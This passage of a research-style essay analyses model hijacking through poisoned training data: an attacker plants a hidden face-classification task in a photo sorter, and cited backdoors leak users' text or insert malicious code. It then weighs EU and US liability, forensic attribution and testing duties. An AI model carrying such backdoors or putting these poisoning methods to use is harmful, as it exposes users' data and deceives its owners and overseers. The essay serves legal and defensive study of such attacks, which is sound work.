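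Access to data that the attacker can't otherwise get is a stronger motive than free computation. In the photo sorter, the attacker supplies each digit and could have classified it at home. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face counter, the pictures might come from the owner's cameras, which the attacker couldn't get by renting a server, and the attacker learns who is in them by reading a published count. In attacks that extract training data, the attacker likewise wants the owner's records, and may be willing to pay far more for them than it costs to run a classifier.

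### Models that do many tasks openly

The argument about free computation depends on the model having only one advertised task. Many people now use general-purpose language models, which do many tasks on request. A user who wants to know whether a film review is favourable can ask the model, and many of these models also accept pictures. Hiding a review classifier in such a model would give the attacker a function that the model already offers to every user.

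A hidden task could still be useful if the model normally refuses to do it. For example, a service might decline to identify people in photographs, and an attacker who had poisoned its training data could make it name them in coded outputs. But an attacker who can download a suitable model can fine-tune it to do the task openly on their own computer. The hidden version would mainly help someone who needed that particular service, perhaps because its model was much more capable than any they could download.

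Otherwise, the attacker gains most from what other people do with the model. TrojanStego hides users' confidential text in the model's replies, and Back-Reveal's agent sends users' details to the attacker's server. An attacker can also tamper with what the model produces. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes planting hidden behaviour in openly available models so that they insert malicious code into particular software projects. He tried this on five models of different designs and found it "alarmingly simple and reliable". This is closer to an ordinary backdoor than to a second classifier, and the attacker gains when the victim runs the code.

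### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of this shows whether anyone has hijacked a model in practice. Salem et al. and He et al. describe possible misuses but name no real service that anyone has hijacked, and Mada's altered coding models were a demonstration. Freeh's experiment used working servers without their owners' knowledge, but it exploited an internet protocol, not a neural network.

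These papers document no case of someone hijacking a model for free computation, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the model's owner might never notice. A better reason to doubt that people hijack small image classifiers for this purpose is that anyone able to carry out the attack could train a small classifier of their own, and could run it on a million pictures for less than a dollar.

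## Who answers for what a hijacked model does

Salem and colleagues claim that the owner of a hijacked model "can be framed" for an illegal service. They add that companies that download hijacked models could face legal liability, and that the marketplaces distributing them could lose their users' trust. They did not test any of these claims. Researchers could test the first by giving the logs and files of a hijacked service to investigators or mock jurors and recording whom they hold responsible.

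The secrecy of the attack also makes it harder to frame the model's owner. The hijacked model's answers mean nothing without the attacker's label mapping, so nobody can accuse the owner until the mapping and the disguising software are found, and those point to whoever made them. If the attacker sold the illegal service to the public, customers would use a website that disguised their pictures and decoded the answers, and they would see its name instead of the owner's. An innocent owner is therefore more likely to face an investigation, bad publicity and the cost of retraining than a conviction.

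### One case, six parties

One of Salem and colleagues' examples is a classifier that sorts people by sexuality from their faces. Suppose a Dutch company offers a free online photo sorter with the ten usual labels. An outsider has added disguised portraits to its training data, labelled "truck" if the outsider believed the person was gay and "ship" if straight. The outsider copies a stranger's portrait from a social network, hides it in a photograph of a frog and submits it. The server returns "truck", which the outsider's table maps to "gay".

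Nobody has tested whether a model can be hijacked to guess sexual orientation from faces. The closest experiment, on other facial features, had a success rate of 73.7%. A face may not reveal sexual orientation at all, but a wrong guess can harm someone as much as a right one.

| Party | Part in the case | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Disguises the portraits and holds the table | Everything except the company's systems |
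| Data supplier | Passes on the pictures, as the attacker or as an innocent intermediary | Where the files came from |
| Model owner | Trains the sorter and offers it under its own name | Training data, weights and queries |
| Model host | Runs the sorter on its machines for the owner | Traffic, and perhaps the model's files |
| Repository | Stores datasets or models that others upload | The files and the uploader's account |
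| Person classified | None, and has never used the service | Nothing |

*SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, distinguishes accountability, a party's responsibility for what a system does, from attribution, the work of identifying that party. The law mostly settles accountability, but attribution may be harder when a model has been hijacked.

### Who processes the personal data

The company's server does most of the arithmetic, but only the attacker knows that it concerns a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, places the main duties on the "controller", who determines the purposes and means of the processing. The attacker is a controller, having chosen the purpose, the portraits and the table. Sexual orientation is among the special categories of data that nobody may process without a specific legal ground, and the attacker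 has none. The attacker might claim the exemption for purely personal activity, but not after selling or publishing the results.

The company's position is less settled. It is probably a controller for the photographs that honest users upload, since it decided to offer the service. For the hidden task, it can argue that it chose neither the purpose nor the data, and that it holds no data about anyone's sexual orientation, only a picture of a frog and the word "truck". In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. That case was about written comments with the names replaced by codes, and a court might decide differently about a picture that still contains traces of a face.

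### The EU's ban on sorting people

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned supplying or using systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer, among other things, their sexual orientation. A company that knowingly ran such a system could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether the ban covers an owner who doesn't know about the hidden task depends on whose purpose counts. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of assigning natural persons to specific categories" using their biometric data. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or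 has someone else develop it, and offers it under their own name.

The Dutch company is therefore the provider of the photo sorter, even if it paid another firm to train the model. Its documents mention only objects, so if the provider's intention decides whether a system is banned, the company has never supplied a banned one. However, the definition of biometric categorisation refers to "the purpose" without saying whose. One could argue that the attacker built a second system out of the disguising software, the company's server and the table, and used that system for a banned purpose. No court has ruled on this argument.

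Ghorbel and colleagues imagine an owner who secretly misuses a vendor's emotion recogniser to track minorities, and the same reading would cover that owner. The ban on inferring people's race applies to using a system as well as supplying one, so the vendor's compliance would not excuse the owner.

#### Robustness against poisoned data

Article 15 of the Act requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary photo sorter isn't high-risk, and a hidden task wouldn't usually change that. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which doesn't include a task the company doesn't know about.

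The duty isn't in force yet either. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows how legislators could deal with abilities an owner didn't intend. From 2 December 2026 it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material and systems where this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards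 listed in the recitals include data cleaning and abuse detection.

The older ban on sorting people has no such wording. If legislators extended the newer test to that ban, the hidden task would count as reproducible, because the attacker can repeat it at will. Whether it was foreseeable would depend on how the company collected its data. A company that accepted thousands of pictures from strangers without checking them would have a weaker defence than one that took its own photographs.

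### Hosts, security and defective products in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, a service that stores information for its users, such as a repository, isn't liable for an illegal file that a user uploads as long as it doesn't know about the file and removes it promptly after finding out. The EU can't impose a general duty on such services to monitor what they store. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the AI Act leaves these liability rules unchanged.

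This probably protects a repository that stores a hijacked model or a poisoned dataset. It fits the Dutch company poorly, because the company runs its own model rather than storing someone else's. A cloud host that runs the model for the company falls in between, since it stores the files but also produces the answers.

In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace couldn't use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties for sensitive personal data in users' advertisements. The ruling doesn't settle how the exemption applies to model repositories, because a file of weights is different from an advertisement that names someone.

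The GDPR also requires controllers, and companies that process data for them, to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't prove the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. This rule would apply directly if a memory backdoor leaked the Dutch company's own training pictures of people. It applies less clearly to the stranger's portrait, which the attacker supplied and the company never undertook to protect.

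The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence, and courts can presume some of these when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a company whose model was hijacked couldn't avoid liability by blaming the attacker.

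But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and loss of privacy don't count by themselves. The person classified could claim for diagnosed depression, for instance, but not just because a stranger had labelled them gay. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that some member states may exclude. That argument would be weak if simply comparing the pictures with their labels would have uncovered the poison.

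### The attacker under US law

US federal law has no equivalent to the EU's ban on sorting people by sexual orientation, so a prosecutor would look at how the attacker used the company's computers. The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. One provision covers anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding their authorised access. Another covers anyone who knowingly transmits code or commands and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation.

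*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applied both to attacks on an imaginary paid image-recognition service. Courts disagreed at the time about whether breaking a service's terms of use could count as exceeding authorised access, so the table has a column for each reading.

| Attack | Access, narrow reading | Access, broad reading | Damage |
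|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a picture to get a wrong label | No | No | No |
| Inferring training data from the answers | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming a model with special queries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model or code before the victim gets it | Yes | Yes | Possible |

#### After *Van Buren*

A year later, the US Supreme Court largely settled the question of access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, which his department's rules forbade. The court ruled six to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, someone either can or cannot enter a computer or a particular area of it, and an improper motive makes no difference.

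The free photo sorter accepts pictures from everybody, so the attacker is allowed to use it too. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that misusing a site one may lawfully access no longer violates the CFAA. That is slightly too firm, because the Supreme Court didn't decide whether a restriction on access has to be a technical barrier, as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* explains. A federal court in California later ruled that a letter couldn't withdraw access to a public website that had no technical barrier, in a case described in ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024). An owner who discovers a hijacker should therefore block the account as well as write to its holder.

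#### Whether hijacking is damage

The provision on damage matters more for hijacking. The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that poisoning very likely meets this definition, because it corrupts the system. A defence lawyer could reply that a hijacked model can do its original task as well as a clean model, or slightly better. The prosecutor must also prove that the attacker meant to cause damage, but a hijacker wants the service to keep working. The prosecutor's best answer is probably that 10,000 falsely labelled pictures impair the integrity of the training data, whatever they do to the model's accuracy.

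Their conclusion about reprogramming is harder to defend. Reprogramming a model and altering a picture to get a wrong label both involve only sending the model unusual pictures, and neither changes the weights. The 2020 analysis finds no damage from altered pictures because nobody has corrupted or deleted any files, and the same reasoning applies to reprogramming. An attacker who matches faces by their scores, as in SnatchML, should face even less legal risk under this provision because the pictures are ordinary.

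Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues asked in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) when an innocuous input becomes malicious and at what point a learning system counts as damaged. These questions remain open. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still calls the CFAA's application to adversarial attacks on AI a significant open question, and notes that claims for breach of contract and interference with property have begun to fill the gap.

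#### Free computation and civil claims

One CFAA provision comes close to describing parasitic computing. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorisation, to defraud. But according to the text in WIPO Lex, a UN agency's database of laws, it does not apply when the attacker obtains only the use of the computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. At current hosting prices, a year of continuous use costs about $500 on a basic machine and $3,500 on a cheap graphics processor. Someone who hijacked a small classifier only to save on hosting would therefore usually stay under the limit, even if their access were unauthorised.

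The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss. In *Van Buren*, the court remarked that both terms refer to technological harm. Pfefferkorn (2022) reports in *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* that lower courts have followed this remark only where their own precedents already defined loss narrowly. The cost of investigating and retraining a hijacked model is more likely to count than harm to its owner's reputation.

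State law may cover more. In *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law*, Geiger and Chopra argue that a 2024 ruling makes any unauthorised use of a computer a crime in Virginia.

### Owners and hosts under US law

An owner who doesn't know about the hidden task is unlikely to be convicted of helping the attacker. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a specific intent to facilitate someone else's crime among the elements of aiding and abetting. The owner supplied the computer but had no such intent. This is the main legal reason to doubt that an attacker can frame an owner by hijacking a model, at least if the court learns what happened.

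A civil claim doesn't always require intent. Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A repository could invoke it for a model that a user uploaded. The company would have a harder time doing so, because the word "truck" came from its own model and Section 230 doesn't protect information that a service helped to create. The company could respond that the attacker supplied the picture, the poisoned examples and the only meaning "truck" had. Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 covers the output of AI models.

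The person classified could instead sue for negligence, but would have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused harm that the law recognises. Each of these is hard to prove. The company had no dealings with this person, and a criminal's actions came between the company's carelessness and the harm.

In 2018 Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues pointed out that courts had no industry standard for distinguishing careful machine learning development from negligent development. They also noted that models often combine academic code, commercial software and rented servers, which makes it hard to tell whose component failed. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raises the question of whether those who host models fall short in their duty of care if they don't check them for manipulation, but doesn't answer it.

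Regulators can also act. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a case against the hotel group Wyndham, in which an appeals court in 2015 let the Federal Trade Commission treat weak data security as an unfair business practice. It also cites a 2018 case in which another appeals court threw out the commission's order that a laboratory maintain reasonable security, because it found the order too vague to enforce. A regulator who wanted owners to look for hidden tasks would therefore do better to specify the checks.

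### Proving who planted the task

An investigator who examines the Dutch company's log finds only a photograph of a frog, the answer "truck", a time and an account. The software and table needed to interpret the answer are most likely on the attacker's computer.

Even with these, showing that the model sorts faces doesn't prove that anyone planted the task. An accuser with a copy of an honest model's weights could compute a frame that reprograms it, invent a table and present the result as a discovery. The investigator should therefore run the same disguised portraits through a clean twin, trained on the same data without the suspicious pictures. If the company's model sorts 74% of them as the attacker intended and the twin sorts 50%, which is chance for two equal groups, the model probably learned the task from the suspicious pictures. If both sort 74%, the disguise is causing the result,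 not the training data.

That test shows how the task got into the model, but not who put it there. The company may have planted it and now be claiming to be a victim. Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of attacking the Port of Houston's computers, used a similar defence in England, claiming that hackers had planted the attacking program on his machine. Experts found no trace of an intruder's program, but Caffrey argued that it could have deleted itself, and a jury acquitted him in 2003.

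One can compare the two explanations by asking how likely each piece of evidence $E$ would be under each of them:

$$\frac{P(\text{owner}\mid E)}{P(\text{outsider}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{owner})}{P(\text{outsider})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{owner})}{P(E\mid \text{outsider})}$$

The log of frogs and trucks would look the same whoever planted the task, so the last ratio is one and the log doesn't help the court decide who did it. Finding the disguising software on a company laptop, dated before training, might be fifty times as likely if the company planted the task as if someone else did. Payments to the company and queries from its own accounts would also count against it. Records showing that all the poisoned pictures came from one outside contributor would count in its favour, but less if the company could have written those records itself.

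The company can't directly prove that it didn't know about the hidden task, but in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove intent. Under the GDPR, the company would have to prove that its security was adequate, so poor records would harm it even if it was innocent.

Courts may also trust computers too readily. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) cites research on Britain's Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of post office operators, largely because the courts presumed that faulty accounting software was reliable. If a court presumed that a photo sorter did only what its owner designed it to do, it could wrongly blame the owner for a hidden task.

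#### What a log should keep

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues recommend designing machine learning systems to support forensic investigation, with suitable logging, alerts during an attack and a plan for recovering from one. For an image service, logging conflicts with privacy. If the company kept every picture, it could later run the pictures through another model to look for the hidden task, but it would also be storing photographs of its honest users' friends and children.

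The company could instead store a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint computed from the file, along with the model's answer. If the police later found disguised portraits on a suspect's computer, they could check whether anyone had submitted exactly those files. But nobody can recover a picture from its hash, so the company couldn't search the hashes for attacks it didn't already know about. Keeping full pictures for a few weeks and hashes for longer would be a reasonable compromise.

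### Should owners have to test?

The strongest reason for a duty to test is that the owner, unlike the person classified, can do something about hijacking. The owner sees the data, the weights and the queries, and chooses whether to accept pictures from strangers. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* recommends regular audits for poisoned data, although it is about systems that apply the law, not photo sorters.

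Whether an audit is worth requiring depends on its cost. A well-known rule of thumb in US negligence law, from Judge Learned Hand in 1947, is that someone is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability $P$ of the harm multiplied by the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the company used a second classifier to compare pictures with their labels. In the earlier example with disguised digits, this would flag about 14,150 of 60,000 pictures. A person who spent five seconds on each flagged picture would need about 20 hours, which would cost about $500 at $25 an hour. If a hidden task would cause $500,000 of harm, the check would be worth its cost if it had more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing a hijacking, but nobody knows the real probability.

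A general duty faces stronger objections. No test can show that a model has no hidden task of any kind, and the published defences against some attacks either miss them or ruin the model. An owner who has to certify that a model is clean would buy the cheapest test the model could pass, and a court might then treat the certificate as proof. A small company or a volunteer who publishes a model for free may not be able to afford any test. Testing also can't remove a task that nobody planted, such as matching faces by their scores.

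These objections apply much less to a duty to carry out particular checks than to a duty to guarantee a result. The law could reasonably require owners who accept outside pictures to compare them with their labels, and owners who use outside training code to review it. A repository can't make such checks on every upload, but it can identify uploaders, keep the original files and act on credible warnings. Requiring this would fit the EU's existing rules for hosts, which depend on what the host knows. Today the law imposes none of these duties for an ordinary photo sorter.

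Outside researchers could do some of the testing. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* quotes a 2022 policy under which US federal prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers who probe their models.

### Records and contracts

Provenance records would help with both testing and proof. For each training picture, the company would record the supplier, the date, the original label and a hash of the file. It could then remove everything from a supplier whose pictures turned out to be poisoned, and retrain. If it also deposited a hash of the whole list with an independent party before training, it couldn't later add an invented culprit without changing the hash. The company could still have submitted the poisoned pictures under a false name, so the records are only as reliable as the checks on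 suppliers' identities.

A contract can require a supplier to guarantee that the pictures and labels are genuine, keep the originals, allow inspections and pay for any harm if the guarantee is false. The company can then sue the supplier without having to prove a crime, and the supplier has a reason to check its own sources. A contract does little against an anonymous volunteer or a supplier with no money. If the attacker supplied the whole trained model, as in He and colleagues' outsourcing scenario, the contract would also need to cover the training code and data.

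A contract also binds only those who sign it. The company can agree with its supplier on who will pay in the end, but it can't use that agreement against the person whose portrait the attacker submitted, or to avoid its own duties under the GDPR.
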